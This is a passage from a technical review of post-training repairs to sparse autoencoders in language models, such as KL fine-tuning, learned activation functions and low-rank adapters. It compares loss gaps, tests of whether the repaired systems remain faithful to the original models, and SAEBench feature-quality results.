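Wright and Sharkey (2024) tried to correct feature suppression after training in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, a year before the KL methods appeared. They fine-tuned different parts of SAEs trained on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Adjusting the scale of the latents or the decoder reduced the suppression. Every variant that trained the encoder made far more latents fire, which they considered clearly undesirable. Karvonen later needed an L0 controller to solve the same problem in ReLU dictionaries.

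Shrinkage can't explain the small repairs in Karvonen's comparison, because the TopK dictionary there was trained without an L1 penalty. Karvonen suggests that shrinkage gives ReLU dictionaries more room to improve under KL fine-tuning.

*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test because it upgrades trained SAEs without using the model's output. It replaces the fixed activation function with a ratio of two polynomials that has 18 trainable coefficients, plus two trainable numbers that set the input and output scales. All latents share the same function. For a ReLU dictionary, the new function starts as an exact copy of ReLU. For JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries, it starts as a smooth approximation of a threshold, which reproduces the original SAE to within 1 to 3% of its reconstruction error. Yin and colleagues then train all the weights on reconstruction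 error, with a penalty that holds L0 at its old value.

They also ran a control that used the same data and training schedule but kept the activation function fixed. These are the loss gaps, in nats, for SAEs with 4,096 latents on layer 8 of Pythia-160M:

| Original SAE | L0 | Original gap | Retrained, fixed function | Retrained, learned function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 122 | 0.404 | 0.358 | 0.187 |
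| JumpReLU | 155 | 0.116 | 0.118 | 0.116 |
| TopK | 160 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.105 |

The learned function closed 54% of the ReLU dictionary's gap, and most of that gain disappeared when the function was fixed. It started as a ReLU and developed a jump near zero, so a latent contributes a substantial amount as soon as it switches on. A correction for shrinkage should have this shape, because the L1 penalty subtracts roughly the same amount from every active latent. Multiplying all of them by one factor would undercorrect the small values or overcorrect the large ones.

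The other two rows are relevant to Karvonen's results. More reconstruction training with a fixed function closed only 4% of the TopK dictionary's gap and slightly widened the JumpReLU dictionary's. Karvonen's experiments lacked a reconstruction-only control, and this is close to one. The model was different and the dictionary smaller, but the result suggests that extra training alone explains little of the 20 to 50% of the gap that KL fine-tuning closes.

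The learned function reduced the TopK gap by 16%, but the reduction depends heavily on sparsity. For TopK dictionaries of this width, it was 1.2% at an L0 of about 20 and 30% at about 640. On Gemma 2 2B, Yin and colleagues' main results use dictionaries with 640 to 1,272 active latents per token. The ReLU dictionary's gap fell from 0.031 to 0.016 nats, while the JumpReLU and TopK gaps didn't change. These dictionaries are so dense that they had little gap to close, and a person could hardly read a thousand active latents for each token.

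The method takes little compute because it never runs the later layers during training. One run uses 20.5 million tokens, about as many as a KL fine-tune, and takes about 22 minutes for Gemma 2 2B on a single consumer GPU. Holding L0 at its target can require up to three more runs. The method looks like a good first repair for an old ReLU dictionary, but the evidence favours KL fine-tuning for a sparse TopK or JumpReLU dictionary.

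### Errors that the original activation predicts

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that a linear function of the original activation $x$ could predict about half of the SAE error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its length across tokens. The contexts that larger SAEs reconstructed poorly were mostly the same ones that smaller SAEs reconstructed poorly.

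Error that is linearly predictable from $x$ may not be the easily corrected error that Karvonen describes, because a correction applied after the SAE has access only to $\hat{x}$. Suppose an SAE never represents some direction $v$. Its error is then exactly the component of $x$ along $v$, with the sign reversed, so a linear function of $x$ predicts it perfectly. But $\hat{x}$ may contain no information about that component, in which case no map on $\hat{x}$ can recover it.

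If the decoder has minimised squared error, the error is uncorrelated with every latent, so no linear function of the latents can predict any of it. The half of the error that can be predicted linearly from $x$ must therefore depend on parts of $x$ that the reconstruction lacks. A linear map from $x$ could pass those parts around the SAE, but the later layers would then receive information that no latent describes.

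Engels and colleagues suggest that the other half, the nonlinear error, may be a different kind of error. They reduced it very slightly with gradient pursuit, which searches for better latent values on each token instead of using the encoder's single pass. A linear transformation of the output of an SAE at an earlier layer reduced it more. The transformation resembles Karvonen's linear map, but its input comes from a different dictionary, which may have kept information that the current one lost. This fits the view that a correction is limited mainly by the information in its input.

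### Massive activations

Massive activations are extremely large values that appear in a few dimensions of the residual stream, mostly at a few token positions. They can make a single direction, the first principal component, account for nearly all the variance. Delisle and Tan argue that this leads TopK SAEs to waste latents. One latent pointing along the component could represent it, but several latents that point partly along it can give the same squared error if their other parts cancel out.

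Their remedy removes the component from each activation before the SAE sees it, trains the SAE on the rest, and adds the exact component back to the reconstruction. They call this a bypass. They compared the loss gaps of ordinary and bypass SAEs with 64 active latents at the middle layers of nine models:

| Model | Variance along the first component | Ordinary gap (nats) | Gap with bypass | Reduction |
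|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.081 | 0.074 | 8.3% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 0.176 | 0.175 | 0.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 0.159 | 0.147 | 7.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.108 | 0.097 | 10.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 0.238 | 0.213 | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.089 | 0.086 | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.115 | 0.065 | 43.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 0.089 | 0.084 | 4.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 0.080 | 0.078 | 2.8% |

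On Gemma 2 2B, where both Karvonen and Chen et al. did most of their work, the bypass closed less than 5% of the gap, so massive activations can't be the main error their methods repair. Massive activations are a major cause of the gap only in the Qwen model.

Latent use is a better explanation than share of variance for why Qwen stands out, since that share is above 95% for GPT-2, Llama and two of the Pythia models. On the few tokens with very large activations (1.4 to 2.9% of the total), the SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen all used about 63 of their 64 active latents on directions partly aligned with the first component. On ordinary tokens, GPT-2's SAE used about 3 latents on such directions and Pythia's about 1, but Qwen's used 27. Qwen's SAE should therefore gain a lot from getting back the 42% of its active latents that it loses this way on ordinary text.

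The bypass isn't a post-hoc method, because it requires a new SAE. It also has a small advantage in these comparisons, since the exact component is a 65th number that the SAE doesn't have to encode. When Delisle and Tan gave bypass SAEs only 63 latents, so that the totals matched, the Qwen SAE kept 99.4% of its improvement in reconstructing everything outside the first component. The SAEs for the three other models they tested kept 68 to 80%.

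A fixed map after the SAE couldn't reproduce this repair, because it can't free latents for other uses. KL fine-tuning might reproduce part of it by changing the encoder, much as the downstream loss kept Braun and colleagues' SAE from using hundreds of latents for the first principal component. Nobody seems to have tried this on a Qwen SAE. The problem may also be smaller in released dictionaries. OpenAI normalises each activation before passing it to its GPT-2 SAEs, and the Qwen Team filters out activations with extreme norms during training. Delisle and Tan's SAEs, by contrast, are small, with four latents per dimension of the residual stream, and were trained on only 5 million activations.

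### Repairing pruned neurons with a linear map

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski apply a linear correction to each MLP sublayer's most active neurons, which were not trained to reconstruct anything. They count a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate features. On Gemma 3 4B, the pruned sublayers reconstruct the original outputs worse than always predicting the average would, and the KL divergence is high.

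They then place a trained matrix and bias after each pruned sublayer:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{recon}}\,y + b.$$

Here $y$ is the pruned sublayer's output, and the matrix starts as the identity, so training begins from the uncorrected model. Training on reconstruction error plus KL brings the KL divergence below that of the transcoders, but the reconstruction error stays substantially higher. The other models tested show the same pattern.

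The improvement can be so large because the reconstruction from pruned neurons starts far from the least-squares optimum. A trained SAE is already near that optimum, which limits how much a linear map can improve it. In Gemma 3, part of the error is also clearly systematic. The model normalises each MLP sublayer's output before adding it to the residual stream, so removing most of the neurons changes the scale of what remains. Shabalin and Piotrowski think this probably explains why the uncorrected reconstruction is so poor, and the trained matrix can easily adjust for it.

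They also added a direct linear connection from the sublayer's input and an extra correction for each active neuron. Both improved reconstruction but not KL, which is the clearest case among these experiments of better reconstruction making no difference to the model's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that some of what transcoders learn is irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

That inference depends on a fair comparison, but only the neurons received a correction matrix trained partly on KL. Training the same kind of matrix after each transcoder, with the same loss, would show how much of the neurons' advantage comes from the correction.

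## Whether the repaired system still computes what the original model does

All of these repairs bring the spliced model's predictions closer to the original model's. But researchers mostly want SAEs to find out how a model makes its predictions, and two systems can make the same predictions in different ways. A smaller loss gap therefore doesn't show whether the repaired system can stand in for the original.

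### Matching predictions without matching the computation

Suppose the original model's score for some next token comes from two layers. Layer 13 adds 3 and layer 20 adds 1, for a total of 4. An SAE is then spliced in at layer 12, and its reconstruction lacks something layer 13 needs, so layer 13 now adds only 2.

One repair could restore the missing information, so that layer 13 adds 3 again. Another could leave layer 13 at 2 and make layer 20 add 2. The score is 4 either way, so comparing predictions cannot distinguish the two repairs. But a researcher who traced the score through the second system would attribute half of it to layer 20, which contributes only a quarter in the original model. The second repair has created an alternative pathway, the kind that Braun and colleagues worried about in KL-only training.

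Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, study only the match in predictions, and say so. They prove an upper bound on the original model's loss from measurements of the spliced model. Leaving out the allowances for sampling error and for latents that did not appear in a calibration set, the bound is

$$\text{original loss} \;\le\; \text{spliced loss} + \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\text{original loss} - \text{spliced loss}\bigr|.$$

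The last term averages the absolute difference in loss over passages. It is stricter than the ordinary loss gap because a passage that splicing makes easier to predict can't cancel out one that it makes harder. But the inequality holds for any second model, even one that shares no weights with the original, and the bound is tight if that model's loss on each passage is close to the original's. A tight bound is therefore evidence about the model's predictions but not about how it computes them.

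### What each method changes

The repairs differ in which part of the system they alter. For a single SAE, the changes are:

| Method | Activation the SAE reads | Which latents fire | What the latents write | Layers after the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL fine-tuning | Original | Can change | Can change | Original |
| Linear map after the SAE | Original | Same as before | Changes for all latents together | Original |
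| Adapters after the SAE | Original | Same as before | Same as before | Adapted |
| Adapters on all layers | Adapted | Can change | Same directions, possibly different amounts | Adapted |

Karvonen measured the cosine similarity between each weight vector before and after KL fine-tuning. The decoder directions moved more than the encoder directions in the TopK dictionaries and the ReLU dictionary with 65,000 latents, but less in the ReLU dictionary with 16,000 latents. So in most of these dictionaries, fine-tuning changed what the latents write more than what they detect.

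Even a small rotation of the encoder can change which latents fire. If the 80th and 81st largest values on a token are 1.00 and 0.99, a TopK dictionary with $k=80$ keeps the first and drops the second, but a 2% change in either value can reverse this. Such swaps mostly involve the weakest active latents, which contribute least to the reconstruction. Cosine similarities alone don't show how many swaps occurred. Counting them requires encoding the same text with both dictionaries.

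Adapters in layers after the SAE don't change its latent activations, but they do change how each latent affects the rest of the model. If a later layer multiplies its input by $W$, one unit of a latent with decoder direction $d$ contributes $Wd$ to the result. An adapter that adds $AB$ to $W$ changes this contribution to $(W+AB)d$. Switching the latent off and recording the change in predictions therefore measures its effect in the adapted model rather than the original.

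With adapters on every layer, old descriptions of when the latents fire need checking too.

### The objection that the model has changed

A researcher who adapts Gemma 2 2B before explaining it will end up explaining a model with different weights. Karvonen gives this as a reason to fine-tune the SAE instead, since many interpretability researchers prefer to analyse the unmodified model. Chen and colleagues concede that changing the model may be unacceptable for some applications, but argue that their training lowers the KL divergence from the original model, so the adapted system is more faithful for anyone who is using SAEs anyway.

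The reply depends on a comparison among four systems:

- the original model
- the original model with the SAE spliced in (the unadapted pair)
- the adapted model with the SAE spliced in (the adapted pair)
- the adapted model alone, with the SAE removed

The objection is that the adapted model differs from the original. The reply is that splicing in an SAE already changes the original model, so the fair question is whether the original or the adapted model, each with the SAE spliced in, is closer to the original model without it. On average, the adapted model's predictions with the SAE are clearly closer, even though adaptation raised the loss on 37% of tokens.

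But many uses of an SAE involve no splicing. Finding the texts on which a latent fires, or training a classifier on the latents, requires encoding the original activations but not replacing them. The loss gap does not directly affect these uses, and adapters can only change the model being studied. The reply is a good one only for people who run the model on the reconstructions.

Even there, the unadapted pair has an advantage that average KL doesn't measure. It differs from the original model only by the reconstruction error, a known vector for each token. Adding that vector back, as earlier circuit work did, restores the original model exactly. Karvonen notes that this error is often among the most important contributors to the behavior the circuit is supposed to explain.

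Adding the error back to the adapted pair cancels the SAE's effect but leaves the adapters in place, so the result is the adapted model alone. In the example above, suppose an adapter at layer 13 makes up the missing 1. With the full activation restored, layer 13 adds its usual 3 and the adapter adds another 1, so the score is 5. A repair that is faithful with the SAE in place thus distorts the model once the SAE is removed. Anyone who combines adaptation with error terms is explaining the fourth system, and needs to know how much that system differs from the first.

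### Distances between activations

Chen and colleagues tested whether the adapted pair computes its predictions differently from the original model. Over 500,000 validation tokens, they compared the activations in the layers after the SAE with the original model's activations at the same places. Adaptation slightly reduced the average Euclidean distance between them and slightly raised their average cosine similarity. They conclude that the adapted pair's computation is closer to the original model's than the unadapted pair's is.

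This is real evidence because the training loss contained no term for these activations. Large errors in later layers were one of the main signs of alternative pathways in Braun and colleagues' KL-only SAE, and they did not appear here. Low-rank adapters on a pretrained model, trained with an SAE that already reconstructs well, may have less opportunity to develop an alternative pathway than a dictionary trained from random weights.

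However, the improvement is hard to explain as a general repair of the activations. If the adapters had shrunk the whole error evenly, closing 40% of the gap would have made the error about 23% shorter ($1-\sqrt{0.6}\approx0.23$), assuming KL grows with the square of the error's length. It would have made the error 40% shorter if KL grows in proportion to the length, as Lee and Heimersheim's measurements suggest for larger errors. A slight reduction means that the adapters left most of the error in place. They may have corrected the few directions to which the predictions are sensitive, changed how the later layers respond to an activation that is still wrong, or both.

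The second possibility is the worrying one, and average distances can't rule it out. In the example, the repair that shifts work to layer 20 leaves the residual stream off by 1 in a single direction from layer 13 to layer 19, and exactly right afterwards. If the rest of the SAE's error has length 20 and is at right angles to that direction, the total error in those layers is $\sqrt{20^2+1^2}\approx20.02$ instead of 20, a difference that an average over many tokens would not reveal.

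### Benchmark scores without the SAE

Chen and colleagues also ran all four systems on general tests of ability. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a short passage. These are the percentages of correct answers, with standard errors of 0.3 to 0.5 points:

| Model and test | Original | Original + SAE | Adapted + SAE | Adapted alone |
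|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, MMLU | 49.3 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 50.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, HellaSwag | 55.0 | 50.9 | 52.1 | 56.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, MMLU | 70.0 | 64.2 | 65.7 | 68.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, HellaSwag | 61.2 | 58.3 | 59.6 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B, MMLU | 72.1 | 70.9 | 71.3 | 72.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B, HellaSwag | 65.3 | 61.0 | 62.7 | 65.5 |

The adapted pair scores higher than the unadapted pair in every row, though by less than the margin of error on MMLU with the 27B model. It recovers 26% to 45% of the points lost to splicing, slightly less than the share of the loss gap that adapters closed in the Gemma Scope sweeps. Scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, are noisier. On the 27B model, the three scores for written answers fell by about 2 to 3 points after adaptation, with standard errors of 1.7.

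Chen and colleagues conclude from the last column that adapting the model does not harm its general capabilities, and point out that the adapted model alone often does better than the original. Their conclusion is mostly right about capabilities, except that the 9B model's MMLU score fell by 1.2 points. That would be about twice the standard error of the difference if the two scores' errors were independent. Because both models answered the same questions, the true uncertainty is probably smaller, so the fall is probably real.

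If the adapters had left the model's computation unchanged, the two columns would be identical, so a gain is as much a sign of change as a loss.

Similar scores don't show similar computation either. On MMLU, the 2B model went from 49.3% to 50.0%. The adapted model may have corrected seven answers in a thousand and changed nothing else, or it may have corrected 8.7% of all answers and made another 8.0% wrong, in which case it would differ from the original on at least one question in six. The published averages don't distinguish these cases. Comparing the answers question by question would, but even complete agreement would only show that the two models choose the same options.

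A more sensitive measure, which Chen and colleagues don't report, would be the KL divergence on ordinary text between the original model and the adapted model without the SAE. Their training loss compares the original model with the adapted model only when the SAE is spliced in, so nothing in training keeps the adapted model alone close to the original. The adapters were also trained only on activations that had passed through an SAE. Measuring the divergence requires only running both models on the same passages, and the result can be compared with the divergence caused by splicing the SAE into the original model. If splicing causes a divergence of 0.10 nats and the adapters alone cause 0.01, a researcher could safely work on the adapted model with error terms. If the adapters alone cause 0.08, most of the benefit is gone.

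A large value of this KL divergence wouldn't prove that the adapted pair computes its predictions in the wrong way. The layer 13 adapter in the example restores the original computation perfectly when the SAE is present but changes the model when the SAE is absent. Researchers can use the divergence to judge whether the adapted model can replace the original, but they need a different kind of test to find out whether the adapted pair works like the original.

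### Taking the system apart

If each piece of a repaired system does the job of the piece it replaces, the pieces should still work in combinations not used in training. If they only work together, they are probably compensating for one another. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to transcoders trained on KL divergence, which serve as a comparison for the paper's main subject, a method for splitting a model's weights into small parts.

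The researchers replaced all four MLP sublayers of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model with transcoders. There are three ways to do this. Each transcoder can read the activations that the original model would have produced, which the researchers call clean inputs. It can instead read the activations of the modified model, which contain the errors of the transcoders in earlier layers. Or one can replace a single MLP at a time and leave the others unchanged. Transcoders that reproduced their MLPs perfectly would give the same result in all three cases.

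Bushnaq and colleagues trained separate transcoders under each arrangement, always on KL divergence at the output, and then tested them under the others. These are the increases in cross-entropy loss, in nats, for transcoders with 8 to 32 active latents in each layer:

| Trained with | Tested the same way | Tested another way |
|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | As low as 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 with propagated errors |
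| Propagated errors | As low as 0.32 | 1.6 to 2.2 with clean inputs |
| One MLP replaced at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 with all four replaced |

The original model's loss was 2.71 nats, so an increase of 3 nats is a collapse in performance. The increase in the last row is much less alarming. Four errors of 0.13 to 0.19 nats add up to between 0.52 and 0.76, which accounts for most of the increase from inserting these transcoders together. In the first two rows, the loss rose far more than the sum of independent errors would explain.

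The second row shows that the transcoders did five or more times worse on clean inputs, which are exactly what the original MLPs would have received. Bushnaq and colleagues infer that each transcoder had learned its MLP's function together with a correction for the errors of the transcoders before it. They call this a compensatory strategy, as opposed to a faithful approximation. Retraining from other random seeds also supports this inference. The average similarity between the best-matching latents of two per-layer transcoder runs was 0.44 with KL training and 0.81 with ordinary reconstruction training, consistent with what Braun and colleagues had found for SAEs.

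Their own decomposition lost between 0.32 and 0.42 nats under all three arrangements. It did worse than the best transcoders on the test the transcoders were trained for (0.42 against 0.23 in one comparison), which the researchers regard as a trade-off for faithfulness. It is stable partly because its training loss already includes random partial removals that resemble both clean and propagated inputs. But when an optimiser searched for the most damaging combination of supposedly unimportant parts to remove, the KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160.

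None of these transcoders was a post-hoc repair. They trained on KL divergence with no reconstruction term, whereas Karvonen's dictionaries start from reconstruction training and keep a reconstruction term to the end. A single SAE also has no earlier dictionary whose errors it could learn to offset. Chen and colleagues' Llama experiment with several SAEs at once is a closer parallel, because each adapter trained on activations that contained the errors of all the earlier SAEs, as in the propagated-error arrangement. Either faithful corrections or compensation for those errors would explain the large drop in loss that they saw.

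### Exchanging layers between two models

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned the same kind of test into a training loss in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*. They wanted to describe how a Qwen mathematics model changed when DeepSeek trained it to write long chains of reasoning. At each of the 28 layers, they kept the MLP from before that training and added an adapter, which is a small transcoder unrelated to low-rank adaptation, so that the two together would reproduce the reasoning model's MLP.

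Let $h_\ell$ be the reasoning model's state after layer $\ell$ and $\hat h_\ell$ the state of the reconstructed model. Write $M_{>\ell}$ and $\hat M_{>\ell}$ for the remaining layers of each, and $p$ for the reasoning model's predictions. The bridging loss is

$$\sum_{\ell} \Bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p,\; M_{>\ell}(\hat h_\ell)\bigr) + \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p,\; \hat M_{>\ell}(h_\ell)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The first term feeds the reconstructed state into the real layers, and the second feeds the real state into the reconstructed layers. With 28 layers there are $2^{28}$, or about 268 million, ways to mix the two models, and the bridging loss covers only the mixes that switch between them once. To save compute, Hu and colleagues sampled one switching point at random for each training step. The full training loss also included KL divergence at the output, the error in the hidden states and a sparsity penalty.

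This test detects the repair that shifts work to layer 20. Passing the repaired model's state to the original layer 20 gives a score of $2+1=3$, and passing the original model's state to the altered layer 20 gives $3+2=5$. The repair that restores layer 13's contribution gives the original score of 4 in both swaps.

Hu and colleagues tested their reconstructed model by using its layers to replace the first $k$ layers, the last $k$ layers or a single layer of the reasoning model. The KL divergence was always lower than with all the layers replaced, so later layers were not cancelling errors from the intermediate ones. The single-layer replacements are the more independent check, because the bridging loss already trains for replacing the first or last $k$ layers.

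Their most useful result for judging repaired SAEs comes from a version trained without the bridging loss. The error in its hidden states stayed very low, but the KL divergence after partial replacement rose substantially, most of all when they replaced the last $k$ layers. Two systems can thus have nearly the same activations even though the layers of one don't work on the activations of the other. The activation distances that Chen and colleagues measured are the same sort of evidence as the hidden-state error, so they can't establish that the adapted layers do what the original layers did.

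Another of Chen and colleagues' experiments comes close to a bridging test. They adapted only the first layer after the SAE, left all later layers unchanged, and still got most of the loss reduction. An adapted layer can therefore produce a state that the original later layers use well. However, those adapters were trained with the original later layers in place. When every later layer has its own adapters, nothing in the training makes them divide the work in the same way.

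### Lower average KL and a worse result on one task

The tests so far look inside the model, but others examine its outputs on one behaviour at a time. The clearest numbers come from *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, which trains SAEs so that linear predictors refitted on their reconstructions agree with those fitted on the original activations. The paper compares three such SAEs on GPT-2 small with three ordinary ones that had the same initial weights, training data and target sparsity. The decoder-preserving SAEs had lower average KL but did worse at choosing between two names.

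One test used 2,048 passages of web text, and the other used 2,048 prompts for indirect object identification, in which the model must complete a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to" with the name that occurred once. The original model gets 99.66% of these prompts right.

| Pair of SAEs | KL on web text, relative to the ordinary SAE | Accuracy on the name task, relative to the ordinary SAE |
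|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% lower | 2.39 points lower |
| 2 | 2.6% lower | 0.88 points lower |
| 3 | 2.2% lower | 1.51 points lower |

Reconstruction error was also slightly lower in all three pairs, and the number of active latents was almost the same, so someone comparing the SAEs on the standard measures would have preferred the ones that do worse on the task. Those SAEs also produced larger errors in the model's margin between the two names, by 0.08 to 0.12 units of score.

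*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* doesn't use KL divergence in training, so its result doesn't show that lowering KL damages particular behaviours. If anything, the pair with the largest improvement in KL lost the least accuracy, though three pairs are too few to establish a trend. KL fine-tuning also changes the loss gap far more than these SAEs changed KL, and a change of that size may well help on the name task. Still, showing that a repair preserves a behaviour requires measuring that behaviour, even if the original model performs it almost perfectly.

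### Tests of repaired dictionaries

Researchers have so far applied few of these tests to SAEs repaired after training:

| Test | SAE after KL fine-tuning | Adapted model with its SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Loss gap from the original model | Smaller | Smaller |
| Activation distances in later layers | Not reported | Slightly smaller |
| General benchmarks with the SAE spliced in | Not reported | Better than before adaptation |
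| KL between the original model and the model without its SAE | Zero, since the model is unchanged | Not reported |
| Clean inputs against propagated errors | Not reported | Not reported |
| Exchanging layers with the original model | Doesn't apply to a single SAE | Not reported, apart from the single-layer adapters |
| Accuracy on a task with a known mechanism | Not reported | Not reported |

Karvonen expects the lower KL from fine-tuning to make circuit analysis more faithful and to help replacement models, in which transcoders stand in for every MLP, but ran no circuit-level evaluation. For replacement models, the results of Bushnaq and colleagues are a reason to check this expectation with clean and propagated inputs before relying on it. A short KL phase that starts from reconstruction-trained transcoders and keeps a reconstruction term might avoid the collapse they saw, but how much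 of that robustness survives 25 million tokens of joint training would need testing.

Exchanging layers doesn't help with a single fine-tuned SAE, because all the layers around it are already the original ones, but mixing positions would. During fine-tuning, the SAE replaces the activation at every token, so it could learn reconstructions that work only when the later layers attend to other reconstructions. To check, one could splice in the SAE at a random half of the positions and keep the original activations at the rest. If the reconstructions are good substitutes for the activations, this should lower the loss compared with splicing at every position, because each token sees some real context. A higher loss would suggest that they are not.

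The simplest check on the adapted Llama with several SAEs is to remove all the SAEs but one and keep the adapters. If the adapters correct each SAE's errors separately, the loss should fall towards the level with one SAE. If they compensate for the combined errors, the loss could rise, as it did when the transcoders trained on propagated errors received clean inputs.

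## Effects on the meaning and usefulness of the features

SAE users mostly work with individual latents. A researcher might find one that fires on texts about San Francisco, label it, and use it to classify documents or steer the model towards the topic. A repair that brings the spliced model's predictions closer to the original's could still hinder this work by changing what the latents fire on or making them harder to label and use.

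Adapters placed after a single SAE leave its latent activations unchanged. KL fine-tuning and adapters on all layers can change them, and researchers have evaluated both methods on SAEBench.

### What SAEBench measures

*SAEBench* (2025) is a suite of tests for SAEs, most of them built around concepts that a person can name. Karvonen co-led the project and implemented several of the tests. Six of them matter here:

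- Sparse probing trains a simple classifier to recognise a concept, such as the language of a text, from only a few latents. High accuracy with one latent means that this latent tracks the concept closely.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for example data in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. Researchers switch off the latents most associated with gender and measure how much of the lost accuracy comes back.
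- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses one classifier for each of several classes, such as professions. Researchers switch off the latents that matter most for one class, and the score is how much more accuracy that classifier loses than the others do.
- RAVEL edits latents to change one fact about an entity, such as a city's country, and checks whether the model's answers about other facts, such as the local language, stay the same.
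- Absorption measures how often a general latent fails to fire because a more specific one already carries its information. A latent for words beginning with E might not fire on "elephant" if a latent for elephants covers it. Lower scores are better.
- Automated interpretability has one language model describe what a latent fires on and another use the description to predict where it will fire in new text.

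SCR is the least intuitive of these metrics. Suppose the biased classifier gets 65% of a balanced test set right, and a classifier trained on unbiased data gets 90%. If switching off the gender latents raises the biased classifier's accuracy to 75%, the SCR score is $(75-65)/(90-65) = 0.4$.

Tests of feature quality depend on different parts of the SAE. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent fired as usual but wrote another latent's direction. Sparse probing accuracy stayed at 0.86 and the automated interpretability score at 0.79, while RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29 and SCR from 0.21 to about zero. Sparse probing and automated interpretability therefore can't detect the effect of a repair that changes only the decoder directions.

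Chanin also recommends against using SCR and TPP at all. With 500 latents switched off, both scores fell as SAEs trained, which would imply that training makes SAEs worse. On synthetic data, where the true features were known, a perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained ones, and TPP at its usual setting barely correlated with dictionary quality. Sparse probing tracked quality reasonably well. RAVEL needs a real language model, so Chanin couldn't check it against known features, but its disentanglement score barely changed from one run to the next.

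### Fine-tuned dictionaries

Karvonen fine-tuned dictionaries from the SAEBench suite on KL divergence and reconstruction error for 15 million tokens. They were ReLU and TopK SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. The results differed by architecture:

| Test | ReLU dictionaries | TopK dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Substantially better | Small, inconsistent change |
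| RAVEL | Substantially better | Somewhat worse |
| SCR | Worse | Somewhat better |
| TPP | Worse | Somewhat better |

The TopK dictionaries also got somewhat worse on an unlearning test, which measures how well switching off latents removes a model's knowledge of a subject.

Karvonen calls these results mixed, which is fair if every test counts equally. They look less mixed if Chanin is right that SCR and TPP are hard to trust, because the ReLU dictionaries gained on the more trustworthy tests and lost on those two. The reverse was true for the TopK dictionaries, so there is little reason to think that fine-tuning made their latents more useful, though the harm also looks small. Most recent dictionaries are TopK or JumpReLU, and there seem to be no SAEBench scores for fine-tuned JumpReLU dictionaries.

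SCR and TPP scores also depend on how many latents the researcher switches off. Karvonen's main results use 20. When Karvonen tried several numbers and kept each dictionary's best score, the gains for TopK dictionaries grew, especially for the wider ones, while the ReLU dictionaries still showed losses. Picking the best of several noisy scores tends to favour dictionaries that scored well by chance. The noise is large for TPP at 20 latents, where Chanin reran the test on one unchanged SAE and found a standard deviation of 36% of the average score.

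Karvonen offers two hypotheses for the difference between architectures. ReLU dictionaries reconstruct activations worse to begin with, which may hurt them on the downstream tests. They also suffer from shrinkage, which may lead them to learn less faithful features. Either problem would give them more room to improve, but neither explains why the same ReLU dictionaries got worse on SCR and TPP, unless those tests are unreliable.

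#### Dictionaries trained end to end

SAEs that Karvonen trained on the combined loss from the start did notably worse on RAVEL, absorption, TPP and SCR than SAEs trained on reconstruction, although the spliced losses were similar. Karvonen suggests that end-to-end training may find fundamentally different features that produce a similar KL divergence. This would fit the poor agreement between seeds in Braun and colleagues' KL-only SAEs.

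Karvonen suspects that correlated tokens in unshuffled batches caused the worse result with the KL loss. However, the reconstruction-only SAE in this comparison was trained on the same unshuffled passages and did better. Correlation could still be the cause, but only if it does more damage under a KL loss than under squared error.

The batch-size experiment, which found no significant difference in SAEBench scores, doesn't settle this either. Karvonen ran it on the short fine-tune, but the poor scores came from full end-to-end training. Because the token count was fixed at 25 million, raising the batch size from 2 passages to 32 also cut the number of updates from about 12,200 to about 760. The scores may have been similar only because fine-tuning a TopK dictionary has little effect on these tests.

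In the same end-to-end comparison, the short fine-tune lowered TPP and SCR modestly. On the TopK dictionaries from SAEBench, which had been trained on shuffled activations, the fine-tune raised both. The direction of the effect depends on the starting dictionary, so a before-and-after comparison on one dictionary is weak evidence about the method in general.

#### How far the weights move

A latent can keep its meaning only if its encoder direction stays roughly the same. In the TopK dictionaries, KL fine-tuning rotated the encoder directions less than the decoder directions. This fits the SAEBench results, in which the scores for sparse probing, which depends only on the encoder, hardly changed.

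Karvonen's plots of the cosine similarities between old and new directions show only the 25th to 75th percentiles of latents, so they omit the quarter whose directions changed most. In a dictionary with 65,000 latents, that is about 16,000 latents, and a researcher who had labelled one of them would want to check the label. The automated interpretability score doesn't test old labels, because it measures how easily a latent can be described, using a new description each time. A direct check would keep the descriptions from before fine-tuning and have the second language model use them to predict the fine-tuned latents' firing. A large drop in accuracy would mean that old labels no longer apply.

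### The adapted model

Chen and colleagues ran SAEBench on one SAE, their own TopK dictionary for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, before and after adapting all the model's layers. SAEBench's RAVEL evaluation was not yet available.

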